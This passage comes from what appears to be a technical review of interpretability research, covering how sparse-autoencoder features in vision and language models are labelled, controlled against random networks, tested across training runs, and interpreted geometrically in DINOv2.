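| Both, inactive patches covered | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.196 | 0.810 |
| Both, heatmap | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 0.908 |

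Steering alone does about as well as captioning on overlap but worse on ranking. Combining them gives the best ranking scores, including for InternVL3. In Gemma 3's later layer, steering alone has the highest overlap, although the paper reports that the combination is best on every measure.

Steering with random directions of the same length gave an overlap of 0.149 and a ranking score of 0.439, compared with 0.204 and 0.691 for real features in the same sample of 1,000. The labels therefore depend on the feature. A third measure, the CLIP similarity between a label and the feature's top images, was 0.186 for real features and 0.179 for random directions, so it barely separates good labels from useless ones.

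The comparison also somewhat favours captioning, because all the measures test which images activate a feature, and captioning starts from those images. Steering starts from the effect of the feature's direction on the language model, which could differ from what activates the feature.

### What captioning and steering each miss

For one feature, captioning produced a description of a bird perched on a branch among blossoms, while steering produced a description of a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked for similar cases among the 300 features for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. In each model, captioning with heatmaps named an animal for 125 features that steering described as background. With the inactive patches covered, this happened for only 23 features in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. Because the 300 features were chosen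 for extreme disagreement, the rate across the whole dictionary is probably much lower.

Heatmaps thus cause more of these mistakes, yet they give better ranking scores. A likely reason is that a drawing of a bird on a branch also contains a branch, so it would activate a branch feature and the wrong label would still score well. The overlap score detects such mistakes better, because the segmentation program would mark the bird as well as the branch.

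Combining the methods didn't help much with this problem. With heatmaps, the combined method still named animals for 116 of the 300 features in Gemma 3 and 117 in InternVL3. When the pictures and the steering conflict, the pictures seem to have more influence on the name.

Steering is better at finding textures and other low-level patterns, but some details in its labels may come from the language model rather than the feature. When shown the blank image without any steering, the largest Gemma 3 model described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller models correctly described a white space. The largest model still gave the best steering labels overall. Steering also activates the feature on every patch at once, which may never happen in a real photograph, so a feature for the left edge of an object would probably be hard to recognise.

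The caption usually scored better when the two methods gave similar labels for a feature. Researchers could therefore trust the labels on which the methods agree and check only the others by hand.

### Reusing a text dictionary with VISTA

VISTA, the method of Kravets and colleagues, skips the labelling of image features altogether. It retrains the connection between the image encoder and a language model so that the image tokens fit the language model's labelled text dictionary, by minimising

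L = L_CE + L_SAE

L_CE is the usual loss for predicting captions and answers, and L_SAE is the dictionary's squared reconstruction error on the image tokens, averaged over the language model's first five layers. The image encoder and the language model stay fixed. After training, researchers can read the existing labels of the text features that are active on a patch. Training takes 200 to 290 GPU hours. Kravets and colleagues estimate that relabelling the dictionaries instead would take about half a million requests to a language model, even for the small Gemma-2-2B.

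To test the labels, another model checked whether at least one label from the three most active features in each layer described something in the image. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, VISTA made such matches about three times as common, averaged over layers. The result was similar on 500 images unlike the training photographs. The test is lenient because only one of the three labels has to match, and a broad label like "animals" would fit many pictures.

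Editing the image tokens is a harder test. On 100 photographs, the researchers tried to remove an object from the model's description, or replace it with another, by changing only the tokens for patches in the box around the original object. An edit scored 2 if it worked, 1 if it worked but the model also invented new details, and 0 if it failed.

| Method | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
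|---|---|---|
| Best dictionary trained on images | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| DINOv2 without the dictionary loss | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The paper reports that VISTA achieved gains of 35% and 47% over the image dictionaries. However, those dictionaries were for CLIP, and VISTA did worse than them when it also used CLIP. The gain therefore depends on both the dictionary loss and DINOv2, which keeps information about an object on the patches that show it. The model also invented details in 49 of the 96 successful removals. For example, after the researchers removed a cat from a couch, it described a person in a white shirt sitting there.

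VISTA's labels describe how the language model represents the picture after training, not the image encoder's own features. We can use them to check how a vision-language model interprets a patch, but not to find out what DINOv2 had learned before it was connected to a language model.

### Do borrowed labels favour concepts with names?

The available words probably limit which visual features can be named, though the limit is stricter for some methods than for others. VISTA can only use concepts that already have a feature in the text dictionary, and Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that rare visual concepts may activate broader, less precise text features. A preset word list has a similar limit, though adding words is easy. Steering and captioning allow whole sentences, which can describe things that have no name, such as the narrow gap between two objects.

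The bias can also enter after labelling. When Ferrando and colleagues mapped the concepts in Gemma 3's image encoder, they kept only features whose best label passed minimum scores, which left about 5,000 of 7,690 active features. The map shows many animals, people, vehicles and plants, but the missing third may contain a larger share of features that are hard to put into words. Counts of concept types in such maps therefore depend as much on the labels as on the model.

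A poor label can also make a concept seem absent. Earlier work had listed features for depth and perspective as unique to DINOv2. Ferrando and colleagues searched their steering labels for these concepts and found apparent examples in Gemma 3's encoder, which learned from captions. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it's a reason for caution about claims that a model lacks a concept. Researchers could measure the bias with Kim and colleagues' hand-labelled features, by running automatic labelling on those that people found clear but struggled to name and counting how many get a correct description.

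### Describing whole activations in words

Researchers who study language models are also trying to translate an entire activation vector into words without using a dictionary of features. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that this is proving tractable at Anthropic, where the interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one language model turns an activation into a short text and another turns the text back into an activation. Both models first learn from summaries of the passages that produced the activations. After this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then train the models together to reduce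 the reconstruction error, which raises the share to 60 to 80%.

The descriptions can get details wrong, such as by naming a king whom a passage about a historical dynasty never mentions. But they capture information that the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to a rabbit in the description with references to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

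Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained these models on activations from text. For an image encoder, captions could replace the summaries at the start of training, and the variance explained would roughly measure how much of an image's representation can be put into words. The measure would be rough because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful description, so the two models could learn to pass information through odd phrasing. Paraphrasing each description before reconstructing the activation would show how much the reconstruction depends on the phrasing.

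## Controls with random networks and repeated training runs

People may be able to label a feature accurately even if the network did not learn it. If sparse autoencoders found interpretable features in almost any set of activations, we would learn little about vision or language models from finding such features in both. One way to check is to train autoencoders on the activations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

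### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested randomised versions of Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In other versions, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest, or used Pythia's weights from before training. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active features on the residual stream and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, they marked tokens in several passages and asked a language model whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature.

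Heap and colleagues also needed a case in which the method should fail, so they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. Even two copies of the same word therefore had unrelated vectors.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights largely overlapped, while the version with random token vectors scored close to chance. In the smallest models, random weights scored lower than trained ones. This result agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

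In the random networks, most features were active on only one or a few tokens, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Fest", which makes them easy to label. In the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens. Only the trained version of the largest model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the random networks preserve sparse structure already in the text. If the input is a sparse sum of feature directions, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, multiplying it by any matrix W gives f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …, a sparse sum with the same strengths and new directions. In a language model, each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector, even if it is random. With about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, these vectors can't all be orthogonal, so a random language model already has something like superposition,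 with single tokens as its features.

Random networks may also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured noise through a small random network, autoencoders could rebuild the output from a few features almost as well as when the input was a sparse sum. They leave open whether this effect matters more than sparse structure already present in the input.

Autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also point out that an autoencoder may be describing a random network correctly, since such a network mostly passes on its input. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare in the way most words are, so the input contains less structure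 for a random network to pass on.

### The missing control for vision transformers

No published study seems to compare how readable autoencoder features are in a trained ViT and in one with random weights. The result for text is a poor guide, because the same word recurs exactly in many passages, while two patches of pixels are almost never identical. A random ViT would probably still pass on colour and brightness, so some readable colour features would be unsurprising. Position detectors might appear too, because each position has a fixed vector, as each word does in text. Features for whales or accidents would be much harder to explain from colour, brightness or position alone.

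The nearest substitute is a comparison of early and late training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small ViT on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data and fitted autoencoders to its class token at several stages. They called a feature class-specific if its activation for one class was more than twice that for any other. After one pass, 70 of 825 active features (8%) were class-specific. The share was 27% after 100 passes and 33% (461 of 1,406) after 300.

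So most of the class-specific features depended on training. But the network had already trained on more than a million images before the first of these measurements, and many readable features, such as those for colours, aren't specific to a class. The 8% may also include features active on only one or two images, which can easily come from a single class by chance.

### Dictionaries with random directions

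Another control keeps the trained network and randomises the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest on the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one version, the feature directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions.

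| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of one-feature probe | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The one-feature probe tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. In the editing test, researchers might copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping French as its language. Label accuracy was also close, at 0.88 for the version with restricted directions and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

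Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. This seems right for labels and single-feature probes, because with 73,728 features in the dictionary, some will match a given concept by chance.

The editing results are less damaging than they look. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. Fixed random directions improved very little on 0.5, while the fully trained dictionary improved on it much more.

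The restricted directions matched the trained ones, but they were not fully random, because the dictionary could still learn a great deal while staying close to its starting point. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

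In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features that produced the activations.

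They also compared trained autoencoders for CLIP with untrained ones of the same design by looking at the images that activated their rarer features. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the random features wasn't always sharp. They judged this by eye, without blind ratings like those Kim and colleagues used.

### Repeating the training run

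If a dictionary lists the features a network really uses, retraining the dictionary should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two TopK autoencoders on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

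They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the share was 30%.

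Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other dictionaries. Some of these unmatched features had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another run responded to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find clear.

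*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier tests on GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries and ReLU autoencoders. They also found ReLU autoencoders to be more stable than TopK ones. In their experiments, the overlap in features between runs fell as the dictionary or the number of active features grew, and rose with longer training.

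In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model, layer and dictionary size.

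Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable features referred to parts of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features.

As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they weren't just noise. Their individual directions within that subspace differed between runs. Suppose one dictionary has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has features along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same space, but no feature in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

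### Archetypal autoencoders

Dictionaries trained on image models are also unstable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 several times, changing only the random seed. When features from different dictionaries were optimally paired one-to-one, their average cosine similarity was 0.54. They interpret this as roughly half the features reappearing and half being new, but the same average could result if every feature had changed moderately. The 0.54 is not comparable with the 42% for Pythia, which is a share of matched features.

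Their solution is to build each feature direction from real activations. In an ordinary autoencoder, a direction can point anywhere, including where no activation ever lies. In the archetypal version, the dictionary D is

D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are 32,000 typical activations, each the centre of a cluster of training activations. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each feature is a weighted average of cluster centres. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the centres (4, 0) and (0, 2) give the feature (3, 0.5). No choice of weights on these two centres can give a feature with a negative entry. Λ is a correction of limited length that lets features move slightly outside the range of such averages.

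On DINOv2, this raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93 and lowered the variance explained only slightly, from 89.5% to 89.3%. Two older factorisation methods were equally stable but explained only 55% and 67% of the variance.

Some of the gain may come from the starting point. In the published code, each feature begins as one of the cluster centres, so two runs that use the same centres start with identical dictionaries. Stability alone is also easy to achieve, since a dictionary of fixed random directions reused in every run would have a perfect stability of 1.

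There is better evidence that the archetypal features are useful. Fel and colleagues checked how closely dictionary features matched the directions a classifier uses for its classes. In a supervised ViT, with the largest dictionaries, the average similarity was 0.50 for the best archetypal version and 0.29 for TopK. But class directions are only one kind of feature, and a network could have many others that don't resemble an average of its activations.

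### Comparisons with simpler methods

If autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses, their features should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes/no questions about text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained probes on up to 128 autoencoder features and compared them with five kinds of probe trained on Gemma-2-9B's raw activations. The five kinds included ordinary linear probes and probes on principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.

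In one study, researchers chose the best method for each question on validation data, then measured its performance on new examples. When they added feature probes to the available methods, these were selected for 14 of the 113 questions, and average performance fell slightly. Feature probes also didn't help on average with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On eight datasets where the test conditions changed, for example through translation into another language, they often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

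Other work on language models found similar problems. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which simple methods steered models better than autoencoders. They also cite a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which made autoencoders a lower priority after negative results. Linear probes have an advantage in such comparisons because they learn from labelled examples of the concept. Autoencoders could still help researchers discover concepts that nobody has thought to label.

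Fel and colleagues made image collages of four objects and tested whether single features could detect each object. On DINOv2's activations, TopK features were right 81% of the time, their archetypal version 95%, and principal components 80%. Always answering "absent" would also be right 80% of the time, because each collage contained four of the 20 kinds of object. The dictionaries had only as many features as there were kinds of object, so the test gives little evidence about large dictionaries.

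Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either an image model's raw activations or its autoencoder features. They then tested the classifiers on other kinds of images. Each cell in the table shows accuracy with raw activations first, then with autoencoder features.

| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
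| Newly collected photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Autoencoder features don't consistently make classifiers more robust, in images or in text. Averaged over the four changed test sets, accuracy fell for all three models, by 0.9 points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for ResNet. The paper presents these results as an improvement under changed conditions, and DINOv2's features did help on four of the five test sets. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty gave no such benefit, so the larger number of inputs to the classifier doesn't fully explain the gain.

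### Which earlier findings still stand

The results from random networks mainly weaken evidence based on how easily people or language models can describe a feature. Kim and colleagues found in a blind test that image features were more readable than neurons in every layer, but this doesn't show that training produced those features. Colour and position features most need a control with random weights. CLIP's feature for Brazil is harder to dismiss, because the flag and the skyline of Rio look nothing alike, and there is no apparent reason for a random network to group them. The DINOv2 features for whole categories, such as whales, have already passed one control, since random directions produced almost no features of this kind.

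Because the learned features vary between training runs, the size of a dictionary is an even poorer estimate of how many features a network has. Pooling several runs would add features, but some would just divide the same subspace differently. Finding more features than dimensions also does not show that a network learned to use superposition, because single tokens can produce this result in a random language model.

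These controls weaken steering results less, because steering changes behaviour that a random network doesn't have. The directions that Joseph and colleagues removed to protect CLIP from misleading writing still affect how it reads text, even if another training run would divide them into different features.

The feature circuits in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* were far more faithful than random selections from the same dictionary. This shows that the method chose the right features from the dictionary, but not that the dictionary was better than one with random directions. Repeating the analysis with fixed random directions would test the dictionary, and repeating it with a new seed would show whether the Granny Smith circuit still combines a feature for green with one for round.

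## The DINOv2 dictionary and the limits of the superposition picture

Every dictionary so far has relied on the linear representation hypothesis, because a sparse autoencoder can only describe activations as sparse sums of directions. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such a dictionary on DINOv2 and found that parts of its geometry don't match the hypothesis. They propose an alternative in which concepts are regions rather than directions.

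The DINOv2 dictionary comes from an archetypal autoencoder, whose features have to be averages of real activations. The DINOv2 model has a 768-dimensional residual stream and four registers. The dictionary has 32,000 features, called concepts, with eight active per token, and it explains more than 88% of the variance.

### Testing the three conditions

In its exact form, the hypothesis describes an activation vector as a sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … over c directions of length 1 in a space of n dimensions, under three conditions:

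- there are many more directions than dimensions (c ≫ n),
- the directions are nearly orthogonal, so that |dᵢ · dⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair and some small ε,
- only a few of the strengths zᵢ are nonzero on any one input.

The researchers set the number of directions and the sparsity themselves, choosing about 42 concepts per dimension and allowing eight per token. The dictionary could still have fit the data poorly, so the 88% is some evidence for the superposition hypothesis. The overlaps are a better test because the researchers didn't set them in advance. Even a dictionary that met all three conditions might not be interpretable. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that the conditions concern only geometry, while the hypothesis also assumes that the directions represent things people can understand.

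Each DINOv2 concept is spread over many coordinates, as superposition predicts. The Hoyer score measures how far a direction is concentrated in a single coordinate. For a vector v of length 1 with n entries, it is (√n − Σ|vᵢ|)/(√n − 1), which gives 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries are equal in magnitude. Random directions score about 0.2, and the DINOv2 concepts score slightly higher but far below 1. This is weak evidence for superposition because the residual stream has no privileged basis, so we would not expect features to line up with its coordinates even if there were fewer features than dimensions.

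### More overlap than chance

To judge the overlaps, Fel and colleagues compared the dictionary with two others of the same size. One consisted of random directions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, but the largest overlap among the 512 million pairs formed by 32,000 of them would be around 0.2. The other approximated a Grassmannian frame, the arrangement that makes the largest overlap as small as possible. Its largest overlap was 0.066.

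The learned dictionary lies further from the Grassmannian frame than random directions do, whereas it should lie closer if DINOv2 packed its features as efficiently as possible. Most pairs of concepts are still close to perpendicular, as Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in the conference version of the paper, but small groups of concepts point in similar directions. The dictionary's singular values, which measure how far it extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions, also fall off quickly. The concepts are therefore concentrated in some parts of the space and nearly absent from others.

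A simpler explanation is that the activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Fel and colleagues note that an autoencoder trained on squared error puts more of its features in the directions with more variance. The archetypal constraint probably adds to this, since an average of real activations can't be far from where the activations lie. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n. If nearly all the variation were in 50 of the 768 dimensions, random directions within those 50 would have cosines of about 0.14, and the singular values would drop sharply after the fiftieth, even if the concepts were unrelated.

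Both comparison dictionaries spread their directions evenly over all 768 dimensions, so neither accounts for any crowding caused by the archetypal constraint. Random averages of the same cluster centres would be a fairer baseline. Comparison with an ordinary TopK dictionary would show how much of the crowding comes from the constraint.

Uneven variance explains another finding less well. Some concepts with opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines, point in nearly opposite directions. Counted as two features, even one such pair breaks the orthogonality condition, because its dot product is close to −1. But the autoencoder allows only positive strengths, so if the model represents shade with one direction, positive for white and negative for black, the dictionary needs two nearly opposite entries for it. Counting the pair as one feature with a sign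 removes the problem.

The toy network also arranged features in opposite pairs, but those features were unrelated and shared a dimension to save space. The features for white and black shirts are more like those for the days of the week, which Ivanov and colleagues gave as an example of sharing that reflects a real relationship.

Near-opposite pairs of features also occur in language models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found them among the most frequently active features in dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

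### Co-activation and position

In the toy network, the arrangement of features depended strongly on which ones occurred together. This connection is weak in DINOv2, where the correlation between two concepts' co-activation and the similarity of their directions is 0.28, so each accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other.

Even this correlation may come partly from the method. Fel and colleagues suspect that any method of this kind produces a positive correlation, because the sum of each pair's co-activation times its dot product equals the total squared length of the reconstructions, which can't be negative. The method may also keep the correlation low. An autoencoder that can activate only eight concepts per token gains little from using two that are nearly parallel, so similar concepts may rarely be active together even where the model would allow it.

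Three concepts also violate the sparsity condition because they are weakly active throughout the dataset. They indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The rest of the dictionary is much more selective, so DINOv2 seems to combine many sparse concepts with a few dense ones.

Linear predictors trained on each layer could identify a patch's exact location up to layer 8, after which their accuracy collapsed. The subspace that carries position shrank from many dimensions in the early layers to about two at the end, roughly a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The early layers are closer to a sparse code, which would have a separate feature for every location. The two coordinates take up fewer dimensions, but every patch has to use them.

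### Concepts without an obvious counterpart in text

Before studying the geometry, Fel and colleagues looked at which concepts matter for naming the object, segmentation (labelling every region of the picture) and estimating depth. For each task, they trained a linear predictor on DINOv2's activations. They scored each concept by multiplying its average activation by how much its direction raises the predictor's output.

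For an ImageNet class, Fel and colleagues typically found two dominant concepts. For rabbits, one is active on the rabbit and the other on nearly every patch except the rabbit. They call the second kind "elsewhere" concepts. These concepts turn off when the rabbit is removed, so they aren't background detectors. The researchers tested this by covering random parts of a picture thousands of times. For each spot, they averaged the concept's activation over the copies in which that spot stayed visible. The activation depended most on the rabbit, even though the concept is inactive there.

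This can mislead anyone who reads heatmaps. A heatmap shows where a concept is active, and people usually assume that the concept is about whatever is there. For the rabbit's elsewhere concept, the map would light up the lawn around a rabbit-shaped hole, so a reader might label the concept "grass" or even conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by their surroundings. Covering the inactive patches stopped captioning models from naming animals when a feature was active only on the background, but here it would reinforce the mistake by hiding the rabbit. A concept can be active away from the thing it depends on because attention lets any patch take in information from the whole picture. Researchers therefore have to change the picture, as well as look at the map, to find out what a concept depends on.

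Elsewhere concepts may be useful because the classifier uses the class token and the average of all patch vectors. Suppose a rabbit covers 56 of 256 patches. A rabbit concept with a strength of 4 on those patches averages about 0.9 over the picture, while an elsewhere concept with a strength of 2 on the other 200 averages about 1.6. The elsewhere concept would also keep most of its strength if something hid part of the rabbit.

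Fel and colleagues interpret these concepts as a form of negation, meaning roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here". In the conference version, they mention a simpler possibility, that evidence for the class is spread over the rest of the picture. The concepts might then be inactive on the rabbit itself because the autoencoder allows only eight active concepts per token, and more specific rabbit concepts could fill that limit. Training a dictionary with a higher limit would help to distinguish these explanations, since the concepts should start to activate on the rabbit if the limit was what excluded them.

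For segmentation, the 50 most important concepts all follow the outlines of objects, such as animal ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. Their directions are more alike than those of randomly chosen concepts. Some of this similarity comes from how the concepts were selected, because concepts that raise the same few outputs must point partly the same way.

DINOv2 was never trained on depth measurements, but a linear predictor can estimate depth from its activations. To see what the depth-related concepts respond to, the researchers altered pictures in five ways, including a blur that suppresses shadows and a warp that bends perspective lines. The concepts fell into three rough groups, which responded to converging lines, to shading and cast shadows, and to changes between sharp and blurred texture, though many responded to a mixture of cues. People use similar cues to judge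 depth with one eye closed.

Hundreds of concepts are active only on the register tokens. They respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style or wide-angle lens distortion. Only one concept is active exclusively on the class token. It is present in every image and may simply identify that token.

Text features can also be active away from the words that caused them, but in most language models only on later tokens. In a vision transformer, every patch can attend to every other, so an elsewhere concept can be active on all sides of its object. Outlines, shadows and lens distortion have no direct equivalent in a sequence of words. These differences concern what the features represent and where they are active, and could all exist in a model that fully satisfied the linear hypothesis.

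### From attention to convex regions

Fel and colleagues think the geometry has a source in the way attention works. Their argument has three steps.

1. An attention head gives each token a set of weights α₁, α₂, … that are never negative and add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … of the value vectors. An average always lies in the convex hull of the points that went into it, the smallest region without dents that contains them all.
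2. A matrix then carries the head's output into the residual stream. Linear maps turn averages into averages, so the output still lies in a convex region, though the corners have moved.
3. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the result is a sum of points, one from each head's region. Mathematicians call the set of all such sums the Minkowski sum of the regions.

In a made-up example, one head averages between cat at (0, 0) and rabbit at (4, 0), and another between white at (0, 0) and brown at (0, 3). A token that is three quarters rabbit and one third brown ends up at (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1). The possible tokens fill a rectangle 4 wide and 3 high.

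The Minkowski representation hypothesis extends this from one attention layer to a model's activations in general. Under this hypothesis, a large set of landmark points, called archetypes, is divided into groups. Each activation is a sum of weighted averages, each taken over the archetypes in one of a few groups. For example, a patch's activation might be the sum of a point near "rabbit" among the animals, one near "left" among the positions and one near "foreground" among the depths. A concept is then an archetype or the region around it. This resembles the conceptual spaces of Peter Gärdenfors, who models a category as a convex region, so that anything between two members also belongs to it.

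Fel and colleagues suggest that the hypothesis explains why steering often stops helping, or starts to do harm, at high strengths. A linear feature can in principle get stronger without limit, but moving an activation past a landmark takes it out of the region the model normally uses. Strong steering may also fail because the added direction outweighs everything else in the vector, as in the steering tests on CLIP.

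The three steps are correct for an attention layer, but they apply to any transformer that uses ordinary attention, including a language model or a network with random weights. They also don't establish landmarks shared by all images, because the value vectors come from the tokens of the current image and each image therefore has its own regions. The proof doesn't cover feed-forward layers, and it covers normalisation only if the scale stays fixed.

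The proof also has a smaller gap. It shows that the layer's output lies inside the summed region, but to show that outputs can reach every point in that region, Fel and colleagues assume that a head can produce any pattern of attention weights. A head in a model of this size has 64 dimensions for distributing attention over 261 tokens, which is too few to produce every pattern.

DINOv2's training gives a better reason to expect shared landmarks. The model learned by comparing images and patches with two sets of about 128,000 prototypes, and softmax turned these comparisons into weights that add up to 1. However, a small network sits between the activations and the prototypes, so the activations needn't have the same geometry.

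### How well the evidence separates the two hypotheses

Within a single image, a few perpendicular directions capture most of the variation between patches, and the patch vectors change smoothly across an object. This remains true after the researchers remove the directions that carry position. They take this pattern as a sign that the patch vectors lie between a few landmarks. But neighbouring patches usually look alike, and most images contain only a few things, so a sum of linear features whose strengths change gradually would produce much the same pattern.

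Fel and colleagues offer three further tests, which they call preliminary. In one, they moved in a straight line from one token's vector to another's and found that the line soon left the region where real tokens lie. A path that hopped between neighbouring tokens stayed close, as expected of a path that follows real tokens. The straight-line result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and should contain the line between any two of its points. The hypothesis could still hold, because only a few groups are active on each token and a point halfway between two tokens would need the groups of both. But the linear hypothesis makes the same prediction, since a point halfway between two tokens with eight active features each can have up to sixteen.

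Another test used archetypal analysis, an older method in which each archetype is an average of tokens and each token is an average of archetypes. With about ten archetypes per image, it reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the autoencoder. This is impressive for such a restrictive method, but it fits new archetypes to each image, whereas the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. It also uses a single group of archetypes, so it doesn't test whether activations are sums of points from several regions. Comparing it with the ten best perpendicular directions for each image would show how much of its success comes from convexity and how much from each image needing few dimensions.

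In the last test, the researchers sorted the archetypes by which ones are active together and found blocks, as the hypothesis predicts. Sorting by cluster tends to make blocks visible in any data with some correlation, so the strength of the blocks matters more than their presence. The 32,000 concepts of the main dictionary showed no such blocks.

The hypotheses also overlap, which is a deeper difficulty. A linear feature with some maximum strength covers a line segment from zero to that maximum, and a line segment is convex. Any model with linear features of limited strength therefore fits the Minkowski description too, with "absent" and "fully present" as the two archetypes in each group. To support the Minkowski hypothesis over the linear one, researchers would have to find groups with several archetypes that separate segments can't describe as simply.

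Fel and colleagues prove that finding the right groups from the activations alone is impossible in general. The 4 by 3 rectangle in the example is the sum of a horizontal segment and a vertical one, but also of a 1 by 3 rectangle and a horizontal segment of length 3. Someone who saw only the rectangle couldn't tell which description matched the heads. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between such descriptions.

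The results also come from one model, DINOv2. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) compared how self-supervised vision transformers store cues to three-dimensional shape. DINOv2 concentrates them in a few dimensions, whereas MAE, which is trained to fill in missing image patches, spreads them over many. Some of the geometry that seems general to vision transformers may therefore be due to how DINOv2 was trained.

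### Curved features in language models

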